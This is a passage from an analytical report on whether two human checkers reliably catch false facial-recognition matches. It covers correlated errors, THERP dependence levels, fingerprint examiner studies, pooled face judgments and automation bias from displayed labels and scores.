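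More focused teaching has done somewhat better. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025) describes a course that taught people to compare the most informative parts of the face, such as the ears, and improved accuracy by 6%. But *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Hahn, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of instruction also made people accept more false matches. Such a course might raise a police force's test scores while making its checkers worse at catching false matches, which is their job under the two-person rule.

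Hahn and colleagues also studied how 27 trained specialists choose which facial features to look at. The specialists saw two faces and had to decide which one matched a third, hidden face, which they could uncover one feature at a time. When they chose the features themselves, they made three-quarters of their decisions after uncovering just one, usually the ears. Specialists who saw only the ears were right 93% of the time. But one of the two faces always matched, so the specialists never had to recognise that neither did, as a checker must with a false match. Comparing features also requires the same features to be visible in both pictures, a limit that *Identity in the spotlight* (2026) stresses, and a hood or long hair would hide the ears these specialists usually chose.

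Long experience may fail to help because checkers rarely find out whether they were right. A passport officer who accepts an impostor, for example, usually doesn't find out. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) recommends training with feedback on each answer and varied pictures of the same people, so that trainees learn how much one face can change. Examiners' training, which involves years of mentoring and deliberate practice, is much closer to this than a half-day course is. Still, nobody has cleanly separated the effects of their training from natural talent.

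### What a competence requirement would need

A capable person with clear pictures and enough time can catch false matches reasonably well, but having the job title does not make someone capable. "Competence" would therefore have to mean a measured result, with separate figures for the false matches a person accepts and the genuine ones they reject. "Training" would have to mean practice with feedback, followed by a test of whether it worked. Because natural ability varies so much, selecting people who are already good at the task may well achieve more than training people who are not.

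The test should resemble the checker's job. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (2025) reports that people's scores on different face-matching tests correlate only weakly, so a good result with studio portraits may not carry over to blurred footage. The best test material would be false matches that the deployer's own system produces at its operating threshold.

Measuring how often a checker accepts false matches requires far more pairs than most tests contain. The European proficiency test had seven pairs of different people. Someone who accepts one false match in five would still have about a 21% chance of rejecting all seven. To show with 95% confidence that a checker accepts fewer than one false match in 20, a test would need 59 pairs of different people, all of similar difficulty, and the checker would have to reject every one.

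*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites experiments in which people became worse at spotting mismatched faces during a long session and under time pressure. The examiners in the European test reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes per pair. Qualifying at that pace does not show that an examiner can judge a live alert in the minute before the person walks away.

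## Independence: how much a second checker adds

A competence test measures how often one person accepts a false match, but a two-person rule depends on how often two people accept the same false match. The second premise is that this is rare because their errors are largely independent. That premise can fail even if the two people have never met, because the same pair of pictures can mislead them both.

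### The chance that both are wrong

If each checker accepts a false match with probability *p* and their errors are independent, both accept it with probability *p*². In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers accepted 21% of the most deceptive false matches. Two independent checkers with that error rate would both accept 4.4% of them.

If the errors are not independent, the calculation also needs their correlation, *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the two people always make the same mistakes. Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. The covariance of the two answers is the probability that both people accept, minus *p*². The variance of each answer is *p*(1 − *p*). Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so:

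P(both accept) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.21 and *r* at 0.5, both accept 12.7% of false matches.

Dividing the formula by *p* gives *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), the chance that the second checker accepts a false match that the first has accepted. This chance is 21% if the checkers are independent and rises to about 60% if the correlation is 0.5.

### How hard pairs create correlation

If half of the false matches fool 2% of people and the other half fool 40%, the average is still 21%. Two people working in separate buildings would both accept 0.04% of the first half and 16% of the second. That is 8% overall, compared with 4.4% if every false match fooled 21% of people.

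In general, the joint error is *p*² plus the variance of the error rates of the individual pairs. This variance is positive whenever some pairs are harder than others, which pushes the joint error above *p*². In this example the correlation is 0.22 even though neither person knows what the other decided, so a blind check cannot remove this kind of correlation.

Adding more checkers helps less when some pairs are harder than others. In this example, nearly all the false matches that two checkers accept come from the hard half, so a third checker would accept about 40% of them, rather than 21%. Three independent checkers would all accept 3.2% of false matches, compared with fewer than 1% if every pair were equally hard.

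Two checkers protect an innocent person only if they rarely both accept the same false match. This requires them to be good at the hard pairs as well as to err independently. If a strict threshold let through only false matches that each fool 40% of people, two checkers' errors would be independent, but both would still accept 16% of those matches.

### The nuclear industry's dependence levels

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long had to estimate how often one human error follows another. Their standard handbook, published in 1983 (NUREG/CR-1278), describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which sorts pairs of actions into five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas with the handbook's equation numbers. In the table, *k* is the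 chance that the second action fails when nothing links it to the first. The last column applies each formula to two checkers who each accept 21% of false matches.

| Level of dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | Equivalent *r* | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0 | 4.4% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.05 | 5.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.14 | 6.8% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.5 | 12.7% |
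| Complete | 1 | 1 | 21% |

When both people have the same error rate, these are the correlation formula with *r* fixed at five values. The example with easy and hard pairs falls between moderate and high.

The levels are a useful vocabulary, but nobody derived their numbers from data. Yang and Park note that the handbook gave no documented basis for the numbers and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Analysts sometimes set a floor under joint error probabilities, because multiplying several small numbers can produce an implausibly low result.

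Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from trials in which students ran a simulated reactor start-up. For eight combinations of two actions, they estimated the degree of dependence at between 20% and 100%. Each estimate relies on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The estimates are probably too high, because all eight combinations had at least one joint failure, and a combination with none would have scored zero. The same student also performed both actions, which is more like one person checking twice than a second person checking.

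### The price of requiring both

The unanimity rule also lowers the chance of confirming a genuine match. The volunteers confirmed 67% of genuine matches, so two independent checkers like them would both confirm only 45% (0.67 × 0.67).

A deployer could instead act if either person confirms, or send disagreements to a third person, which gives the same result as a majority vote of three. The next table compares these rules for checkers with the volunteers' error rates. Its last column uses the mixture of easy and hard false matches from the earlier example.

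| Rule | Genuine matches confirmed | False matches accepted, all equally hard | False matches accepted, half easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 67% | 21% | 21% |
| Both must confirm | 45% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Either may confirm | 89% | 38% | 34% |
| Third person settles disagreements | 75% | 11% | 18% |

If errors are independent, the third-person rule beats a single checker on both measures. It looks much weaker when some pairs are harder than others, because the tie-breaker tends to accept the same look-alikes, and false acceptances fall only from 21% to 18%. A deployer that used the gap in Article 14(5) to have a third person settle every split would move from the second row of the table to the fourth and accept more than twice as many false matches.

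Requiring two checkers to agree is less worthwhile when more of the system's alerts are correct, because a larger share of the second checker's rejections are then genuine matches. In the Western Australian trial, which had 283 correct alerts and nine wrong ones, adding an independent second checker with the volunteers' error rates would stop one or two more false matches and lose another 63 genuine ones. At the 2017 football final in Cardiff, where 2,554 of 2,632 alerts were wrong, the same second checker would have stopped about 424 more false matches and lost another 17 genuine ones. As with a single checker, the real losses would probably be smaller, but the contrast between the two cases would remain.

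### Extra information or just extra caution

A police force could also cut false acceptances by telling one checker to be stricter. A stricter checker would also reject more genuine matches, so the fair comparison is between two ordinary checkers and one checker strict enough to accept the same share of false matches. The bell-curve model used earlier for sensitivity gives a rough comparison, assuming that the checkers' errors are equally correlated on genuine and false matches.

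| Correlation | False matches accepted | Genuine confirmed by two checkers | Genuine confirmed by one stricter checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 45% | 32% |
| 0.22 | 8% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 56% | 54% |

At the same level of safety, two independent checkers confirm 13 percentage points more of the genuine matches than one more careful checker, because the second adds real information. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain is only two points. The second checker still stops false matches, but almost all of the benefit comes from the stricter process, and the force could get nearly the same result by asking one person to be more careful.

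### Fingerprint examiners: false identifications

Fingerprint research offers the best measurements of joint error, because large tests give the same pair of prints to many examiners. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a study by the FBI and the research organisation Noblis in which 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a "latent" print, the kind people leave by accident at a crime scene, and a print from a known person. The pairs from different fingers came from difficult results of searches in an FBI database of more than 58 million people, so they were the sort of look-alikes that a checker receives from an automated search.

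The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of about 0.1%. Five examiners made the six errors, and no two made the same one. On one of these pairs, one of 30 examiners reported a match, while 24 correctly ruled one out. Ulery and colleagues conclude that routine blind checks would probably have caught all six errors.

Six errors is a small sample, however. An average of 23 examiners saw each pair, so other examiners gave roughly 130 opinions on the pairs involved, and none repeated the mistake. A second examiner could still be more than ten times as likely as usual to err on a pair that a colleague had wrongly matched. Even at that rate, the second examiner would catch about 98 in every 100 false identifications, so the practical conclusion holds despite the small sample.

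The errors may also have a common cause. The six errors involved five latent prints, and four of those came from galvanised metal treated with a light grey powder, which often made the ridges look light instead of dark. Only 18% of the latent prints in the different-finger pairs had that background. In a laboratory that handled many such prints, errors might coincide more often than they did in the test.

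The successor study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), used the FBI's newer and larger database, which can supply closer look-alikes. It collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners, who made false identifications in 0.2% of their responses to prints from different fingers. As in the earlier study, no two examiners made the same false identification. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database had raised the error rate.

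This second result is stronger than the first. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports 11,394 responses to 151 pairs of prints from different fingers, or about 75 examiners per pair. A rate of 0.2% implies about 20 false identifications, each on a pair that dozens of other examiners also judged. If any of those pairs had fooled 40% of examiners, or even 5%, more than one examiner would almost certainly have misidentified it.

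One examiner made most of the false identifications, so the 0.2% average describes neither that person nor a typical colleague, and an organisation should be careful when using it. A second checker helps most in this situation, because almost anyone else will catch an error that comes from the examiner rather than from the prints.

### Fingerprint examiners: wrong exclusions

Examiners also make the opposite error, declaring that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. These wrong exclusions are far more common than wrong identifications, and different examiners do make them on the same pair of prints.

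In the 2011 test, examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-finger pairs they compared, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. The rate was 5.3% of all the same-finger pairs they received, including those with latent prints too poor to compare. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the real figure at 0.85%, because many examiners wrongly excluded some of the same pairs. For example, 13 of 29 examiners excluded a latent print that had probably twisted as the finger touched the surface, and none identified it correctly.

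Based on these numbers, the chance that a second examiner repeats a wrong exclusion is about 16%, three times the rate for independent errors. In the 2025 study, examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of same-finger pairs, and other examiners reproduced 15% of those errors. If that 15% is also the chance that a second person repeats the mistake, both studies imply a correlation of about 0.11, which is between the nuclear handbook's low and moderate levels. A second examiner would then catch around 85% of wrong exclusions.

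Asking the same person again works less well. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the original examiners after about seven months without telling them they had seen the prints before. Counting some further retests, examiners repeated 30% of their own wrong exclusions, about twice the rate at which a different examiner would make the same errors. They repeated none of the four false identifications that the researchers showed them again. Some errors thus seem to be slips that a second look would correct, while others seem to come from the examiner's habits or from the prints themselves.

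Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, traced much of the disagreement to personal thresholds, meaning how much detail each examiner requires before reaching a conclusion. Under a unanimity rule, the stricter examiner therefore usually decides the outcome. The loss of correct identifications can still be modest. Second examiners reproduced 87% of them in the earlier tests, so requiring two examiners to agree would have lost about one in eight. Examiners tend to agree on clear prints, which helps limit this loss.

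People who compare faces may not do as well. Fingerprint examiners are specialists who can answer "inconclusive" or reject a print as too poor to use, and in 2025 they gave one of those answers for about 30% of the different-finger pairs. They accept a false match perhaps once in several hundred comparisons. The untrained face reviewers accepted one in five of the hardest false matches, so two of them could accept the same one far more often.

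### Pooling judgments of faces

In most face research, people answer alone and a researcher then measures how accurate their combined answers are. White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, used answers from 300 people who had each judged whether 168 pairs of faces showed the same person or different people. Individually, they were right 90% of the time. The researchers then formed groups by computer and took each group's majority vote, counting a tie as "same".

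Groups of two did worse than individuals. For false matches, this follows from counting ties as "same", because a group of two then accepts a match if either member does. Individual participants accepted 12% of false matches, so two independent members would accept about 23%. The paper also reports that groups of two did worse on genuine matches, which is puzzling because the tie rule can only add confirmations. Groups of four did better than individuals on both genuine and false matches.

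The results improved when people rated each pair on a seven-point scale and the researchers averaged the ratings. Two students together scored 0.949 on the area under the curve, against 0.907 for one. On a harder test, in which participants rated how likely the faces were to belong to the same person, the score rose from 0.809 for one participant to 0.881 for two and 0.971 for eight. Averaging works better because it keeps each person's degree of confidence. If one checker is certain that the faces differ and the other leans slightly towards "same", the average favours "different", whereas a yes-or-no vote would be tied.

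The wording of the question also mattered. When participants rated how similar the photographs looked, instead of how likely they were to show one person, accuracy stopped improving once about ten people's ratings were averaged, and it stayed well short of perfect. Averaging cannot correct an error that everybody shares, and participants consistently saw some photographs of different people as more alike than some photographs of the same person.

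In *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues used a task much closer to checking a database search. Students compared a passport photograph with four faces that the Australian passport office's software had picked out as similar. Averaging three people's ratings raised the score from 0.873 to 0.941. Groups of three people who had all done well on earlier face tests scored 0.963. Gains levelled off at about eight people, in line with a 2018 study by Jeckeln and colleagues that the paper cites.

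These researchers also found that some teams did better than their members' individual accuracy would predict. The advantage partly persisted a week later, but it disappeared under a measure that excludes people's leanings towards "same" or "different". The good teams seem to have combined people with opposite leanings, rather than people who noticed different things. Opposite leanings cancel out when answers are averaged, but not under a unanimity rule, because the person who leans towards "different" can always refuse. A manager who pairs a lenient checker with a strict one under that rule therefore gets mostly the strict one's answers.

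Carragher and Hancock separated errors on genuine pairs from errors on false ones. In their first experiment, overall accuracy rose from 81.8% for one person to 84.9% for two and 88.5% for three, but most of that gain came from genuine pairs. The share of false pairs accepted fell only from 21.3% to 20% and then to 18.3%. This was partly because participants took the test three times and became more inclined to answer "same", and the groups included some of those later answers. In the second experiment, which spread the three tests over three weeks, acceptance of false pairs fell further, from 22.7% to 18.5% and then to 15.2%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well two people stop false matches.

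Answers from different people were also more useful than repeated answers from one person. In the first experiment, three answers from one participant gave 84% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for three participants. Two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.54, but this is not a suitable value for *r* in the formula for joint error, because it covers genuine and false pairs together and so largely reflects both people correctly seeing genuine pairs as more alike.

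How well a unanimity rule works depends on how often two people accept the same false match. An experiment can estimate this from the share of people who accept each false match. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, about 200 volunteers judged each algorithm's false matches, enough to estimate that share well for each match. A deployer could do the same with past false matches from its own system.

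### Partners who talk and programs that disagree

Letting the two people discuss the pictures can improve accuracy, but it usually doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar face matching*, found in four experiments that people working in pairs were more accurate than people working alone. The gain generally came from adopting the more accurate partner's answer, although both partners improved when the task was difficult. Carragher and Hancock note that researchers get similar gains by combining the answers of people who never interact. An organisation can therefore keep the checks separate, as Article 14(5) requires, without losing much accuracy.

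A different program may supply some of the independence that a second person lacks. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier studies in which combining a person's answer with an algorithm's, or the answers of two algorithms, also improved accuracy. In the strictest band that Edakoth and colleagues tested, the four algorithms falsely matched nine different pairs in total, and only three of those were false matches for more than one algorithm. This is weak evidence, because the other six might still have passed a second algorithm's threshold. The Act does not let software replace either checker, but a deployer could have a second product compare the two faces before the people see them. That might remove some of the look-alikes that would have fooled both people.

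## Deference to the system: when both checkers have seen its answer

Two checkers who never speak can still make the same mistake because both have seen the same answer from the system. The third premise is that each person really checks, and automation bias can undermine it for both at once. In most experiments, a wrong answer from the system makes people worse at catching a false match. The same people also reject many correct answers, which raises the question of whether anyone should be able to overrule an accurate system.

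### How one answer misleads two people

Suppose people accept 20% of false matches when they see only the two pictures, and 30% when the screen also shows the word "match". Each checker's error rate rises by half, but the chance that both accept a false match more than doubles, from 4% to 9%, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

A displayed score adds a second problem because it varies from case to case. Suppose a high score raises each checker's acceptance rate to 30% on half of the false matches, and a low score reduces it to 10% on the other half. Each checker still accepts 20% on average, but the share of false matches that both accept rises from 4% to 5%, because their mistakes are now more likely to fall on the same cases. Both problems remain even if the checkers work in separate rooms.

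### Labels beside the faces

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, the psychologists Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann imitated the screen that an officer watches while supervising automatic passport gates. Students compared 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The researchers assigned the labels themselves instead of using real software, and rotated them so that each pair appeared with a right, a wrong and an unresolved label equally often. This separates the effect of the label from the difficulty of the faces.

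Each of the three experiments used 30 new students. In the first, the researchers told students to ignore the labels, but the labels still affected their answers. They accepted 39% of the false pairs labelled "same" and 31% of those labelled "different". In the second, the researchers told students to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, which is close to what a real checker is told. These students accepted 52% of the false pairs labelled "same" and 31% of those labelled "unresolved".

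The third experiment first gave the students reasons to trust the labels. They saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the session, and in the first third they also learned after each answer whether they were right. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, accuracy on false pairs was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. The gap had been 22 points in the second experiment and 8 in the first. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled false pair, so the 39-point figure is based on 30 answers and could easily be too high or too low. Still, the students' situation resembled that of an officer whose system has been right for weeks.

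### Leaning towards "same" without seeing less

A label could do harm in two ways. It might draw attention away from the faces and so lower people's sensitivity, *d*′. Or people might see the faces just as well but need less evidence before answering "same", which would lower the criterion, *c*.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They gave volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of 343 people. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label giving the supposed decision of a computer or another person. For each pair, half of this second group saw the label "same" and half saw "different".

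Volunteers accepted 19% of false pairs and confirmed 70% of genuine ones without a label, compared with 25% and 72% with the label "same" and 17% and 66% with "different". The criterion was clearly lower for "same" (0.05) than for "different" (0.27). Sensitivity was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different", and differences that small could be chance. The labels therefore seem to have mainly changed how much evidence people required before accepting a pair. They had the same effect whether they were attributed to a person or a computer.

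The average rating moved by 0.39 of a step on the paper's seven-point scale of certainty. The paper describes the shift as a full step, which is true near the middle of the scale, where a step separates "not sure" from "somewhat certain".

The second student experiment's results fit the same explanation. Grouping its published averages by label gives a rough sensitivity of 1.0 for "same", 0.9 for "different" and 1.1 for "unresolved", but the criterion moves from −0.54 for "same" to 0.06 for "different".

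Removing the labels would be the only remedy if they made people see less. If they mainly lower people's standard of evidence, an organisation could also compensate by requiring more certainty before anyone confirms a match.

### Hidden faces make the label stronger

People rely more on the system when the pictures contain less information. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the task with 150 people and, for one group, digitally covered the lower half of one face in each pair. The gap in criterion between the two labels was 0.21 without masks, almost the same as before, and 0.45 with them. People who saw masked faces accepted 33% of the false pairs labelled "same" and 13% of those labelled "different".

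Sensitivity for masked faces also looked lower when the label was "same" (0.67) than when it was "different" (1.19). The margins of error overlap, but labels may still sometimes affect how well people compare faces. The volunteers' average certainty was identical with and without masks, which suggests they did not notice how much they were relying on the label. Blurred security footage also hides much of a face, so it could plausibly have a similar effect.

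The next table estimates how these labels would affect two checkers who must both confirm a match. It assumes that their errors are independent once both have seen the same label.

| Experiment | What both checkers see | False pairs one accepts | False pairs both accept | Genuine pairs both confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Faces only | 19% | 3.6% | 49% |
| | Label "same" | 25% | 6.3% | 52% |
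| Fysh and Bindemann, second experiment | Label "unresolved" | 31% | 9.6% | 55% |
| | Label "same" | 52% | 27% | 72% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | Faces only | 14% | 2.0% | 48% |
| | Label "same" | 21% | 4.4% | 67% |

The label raises the share of false pairs that both checkers accept by 1.7 to 2.8 times. It also raises the share of genuine pairs that both confirm, slightly in the first experiment and considerably in the other two. An organisation that hides the system's answer should therefore expect to accept fewer false matches but also to lose more genuine ones.

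### Ranked lists, scores and criminal records

The order of names on a candidate list shows the system's answer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2012 study in which Dror and colleagues ran real database searches and shuffled the results before giving them to working fingerprint examiners. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. Their training evidently did not prevent this. Two examiners who receive the same ranked list would both give the top print extra attention.

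Stewart and Kukucka tested the equivalent for faces on 149 members of the public. Participants compared a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent, whom face recognition software had supposedly found. In one task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, assigned at random. People rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the robber, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores made no difference to whom they picked. Among the 110 people who identified someone, about a third chose the candidate with each score.

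This does not show that scores are harmless. Three-quarters of participants picked one of the three men, but all three scores were high and no group saw the same faces without scores, so we can't tell whether the scores made people more likely to pick someone.

Background information had the opposite pattern, affecting ratings weakly and choices strongly. In a second task, the screen randomly assigned each of the three candidates a different background: convictions for similar crimes, being in prison at the time of the robbery, or past service in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions and 26% chose the man in prison, who could not have done it. The researchers suspect that inattentive participants noticed the word "prison" but missed the alibi. Only 14% of participants passed the attention check as originally planned.

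The two tasks also used faces of different races, so comparing them cannot show whether a criminal record is more misleading than a score. Some real systems display both. Professionals can be influenced in this way too. In an earlier study that the paper cites, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own past judgments after learning of a supposed confession or alibi.

### When nearly every match is genuine

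In most laboratory tests, half of the pairs show different people. At work, false matches can be much rarer, and this rarity makes people more likely to answer "same". *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only a tenth of all pairs were.

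Their own study used 160 pairs, 16 of which showed different people. The software was real and judged every pair correctly. The 110 participants rated each pair on their own and again after seeing the software's output, and they knew the software had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. Seeing the output made them better at telling whether a pair showed the same person, but none of them scored 100%, which they could have done by copying the software's answers.

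Half of the participants saw a similarity score with a marked threshold, and the rest saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups had the same sensitivity, but those who saw only the verdict leaned further towards "same" and so missed more of the false pairs. The software also swayed them as much on borderline pairs as on easy ones, whereas people who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold.

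The verdicts may not have caused the bias towards answering "same". A third group of 111 people, who saw no software output, was about as biased towards "same" as the verdict group. The shortage of mismatches may have created this bias, and the scores may have counteracted it. The software made no mistakes, so the study did not test how people respond to false matches.

In a later comparison, Kokje and colleagues had 78 people judge blocks of pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatched. People again leaned towards "same" in the two blocks with few mismatches, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between blocks. That result is weak evidence about real checkers, because the 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatched pairs. Where nearly all alerts are correct, as in Western Australia, both checkers have the same reason to expect a genuine match.

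### Overruling a system that is right

People can also defer too little. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that an accurate system improved people's performance, but people using it still did worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers. They also missed many of its errors, even when the researchers placed those errors on the pairs that people find easiest.

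In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) truthfully told 160 people that a simulated system was right 95% of the time. Participants judged 82.2% of pairs correctly when working alone and 91.3% when they could see the system's answer, which was still below the system's own accuracy. Most had expected to score below 95%, so they apparently knew that they would overrule some correct answers.

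Each person saw 40 pairs with the system's answer, and two of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply that a typical participant corrected 1.1 of the two errors but overturned about 2.6 of the 38 correct answers, and so would have scored higher by always agreeing with the system.

The system's wrong answers also made people less accurate. On the same kind of error pairs, people got 78% right without seeing the system's answer but only 56% right with the wrong answer on screen. The same people thus both deferred to the system and overruled it needlessly during one short session.

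At these rates, a person improves the overall result only if the system is wrong more than about 11% of the time. Many modern systems are wrong less often, which supports a serious objection to any human check. White and colleagues made a similar point in 2015 about passport staff who erred on about half of their candidate lists. They suggested halving the software's laboratory score to estimate its accuracy in use.

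Some evidence for combining people and software also applies poorly to a two-person rule. Barragan and colleagues suspect that the gains in earlier research came largely from people noticing genuine matches that an algorithm had missed, for example because of a mask or an injury. Checkers who see only reported matches cannot correct such misses.

### What a lost match is worth

The objection relies on overall accuracy, which is the wrong measure for this job because it counts a lost genuine match and an accepted false one as equally bad. Someone who copies every answer from a system that is 95% accurate also scores 95%, but stops no false matches. In the 2024 study, 37 participants scored exactly 95% with the system's help. Eight of them had accepted every answer, while another eight had overturned two correct answers but corrected both of the system's errors, which would have protected an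 innocent person.

Trust also had mixed effects. The 130 people who said they trusted the system improved more with its help than the 30 who did not, but they corrected fewer of its errors, an average of 1.06 out of two compared with 1.33. An employer who selects checkers by their overall accuracy when using the system could therefore end up with people who rarely question it.

The reply still has to account for the genuine matches lost. At the 2024 rates, one checker reviewing the 283 correct and nine wrong alerts in Western Australia would stop about five false matches and reject about 19 genuine ones, or roughly four genuine matches lost for each false one stopped. A second checker with the same rates and independent errors would stop about two more false matches and reject another 18 genuine ones, or roughly eight for each. These estimates are rough because the experiment's averages mix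 false matches with missed ones.

Losing four matches to spare someone a wrongful arrest may be reasonable when the people on the list are wanted for shoplifting, since the police will probably have other chances to find them. It is harder to defend when the list contains people who may kill someone in the meantime. With either list, the second checker loses more than four matches for each wrongful arrest prevented, so the argument for having a second checker depends more heavily on how much harm a false match would do.

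### Warnings and accuracy figures

The simplest remedy is to tell checkers that the system makes mistakes. Barragan and colleagues tried this with masked faces and a further 497 people, including a comparison group who saw neither masks nor labels. They told some participants that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. The gap in criterion between the two labels was 0.45 without an accuracy figure, and it fell to 0.16 with the 65% figure and 0.25 with the 95% figure. The researchers concluded that people who know the algorithm can make errors are less biased by it.

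That conclusion is little reassurance to a checker who sees only reported matches. People accepted 33% of the false pairs labelled "same" when they had no accuracy figure, and 29% or 32% when they had one. For false pairs labelled "different", acceptance rose from 13% without a figure to 24% or 21% with one. The figure therefore reduced the labels' influence mainly by making people less likely to follow the "different" label, which had been helping them reject false matches.

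Kokje and colleagues also found little benefit. They told 94 people that software was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, though it was always right about 93% of the time. People did much worse on the pairs the software got wrong, and the stated accuracy did not reliably change this. There were only 14 such pairs, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Telling people to ignore the answer may help more. The students told to do so accepted 39% of the false pairs labelled "same", compared with 52% among those told to check. But these were separate small groups, and the students told to ignore the labels did not fully manage it.

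### Changing how the screen presents the answer

Replacing the verdict with a score looked promising in the study of rare mismatches. Kokje and colleagues instead tested adding a score to the verdict, with 75 people seeing either a verdict alone or a verdict with a similarity percentage. The percentage raised overall accuracy by about one point, but only because people accepted more of the right answers. It did not help them catch wrong answers, and it made them more certain of their decisions in general.

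The researchers suggest that a score on its own encourages people to weigh the evidence, whereas a score beside a verdict just makes the verdict more convincing. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their software and faces. A score can give checkers reason to doubt a verdict only when it is near the threshold, but in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, the false matches with the highest scores fooled people most often.

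For candidate lists, Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and biographical details and putting the faces in random order. Some fingerprint specialists have proposed the same for print searches. This removes the cue that misled the examiners, but it also removes a guide to where the match is likely to be. Italy's police system returns 50 candidates from a database of more than ten million images, and in a shuffled list of that length the right face could be anywhere. Longer lists also tend to reduce accuracy. A deployer could limit both problems by discarding the low-scoring candidates before shuffling the rest.

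Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) compared layouts for the Italian system in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. They divided 180 people into nine groups, which differed in whether they saw the faces one at a time, four at a time or several together, and in whether the similarity percentages were visible, hidden, or visible with an instruction to disregard them. When the person to be identified was not in the list, people who saw several faces together made fewer false identifications than those who saw them one or four at a time.

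This conflicts with Stewart and Kukucka's advice to show candidates one at a time, which draws on research with eyewitnesses. In the Italian experiment, participants had five seconds to memorise the target face before seeing the list, although they could call it up again beside any candidate. A checker normally has both pictures available throughout, so a police force would need to test the layouts on its own task before choosing one.

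### Judging before seeing the answer

A stronger remedy is to have each checker record a judgment before seeing the system's answer. In three experiments reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed people the software's advice only after their own first decision, only on request, or only when it disagreed with them. People were less likely to follow advice that contradicted a decision they had already made, and they rejected wrong advice with more confidence. But they also rejected more of the correct advice, and overall performance did not differ significantly.

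That trade-off could be worthwhile for a check meant to stop false matches, for the same reason that losing some genuine matches can be. But much depends on whether a checker's first or revised answer counts. If checkers may change their answer after seeing the system's, many will move towards it. In a student thesis, Hua (2023) had 56 people decide first and then answer again with the system's decision on screen. Their accuracy rose. Revising helps when the system is right, but it also gives checkers a second chance to accept a false match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest allowing such changes only if the record shows both answers. An organisation could go further and treat a first answer of "different" as final unless someone finds other evidence of a match.

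What checkers have learned from earlier cases can also affect their judgment even when they judge first. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, people rated every pair before seeing the software's answer to it. Those who received only verdicts still leaned towards "same" in these initial ratings, as early as the first quarter of the session.

An officer who receives a live alert already knows the system's answer, even if the screen shows no label, score or rank. To hide that answer, the organisation would have to mix in pairs that the system did not match. Stewart and Kukucka propose something similar for candidate lists, adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who had already died. Such additions would also make mismatches more common, which might reduce the lean towards answering "same". They are practical for old footage, but an officer with a minute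 before someone walks away has little time to judge extra faces.

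## Deference to the first checker: blind and informed second checks

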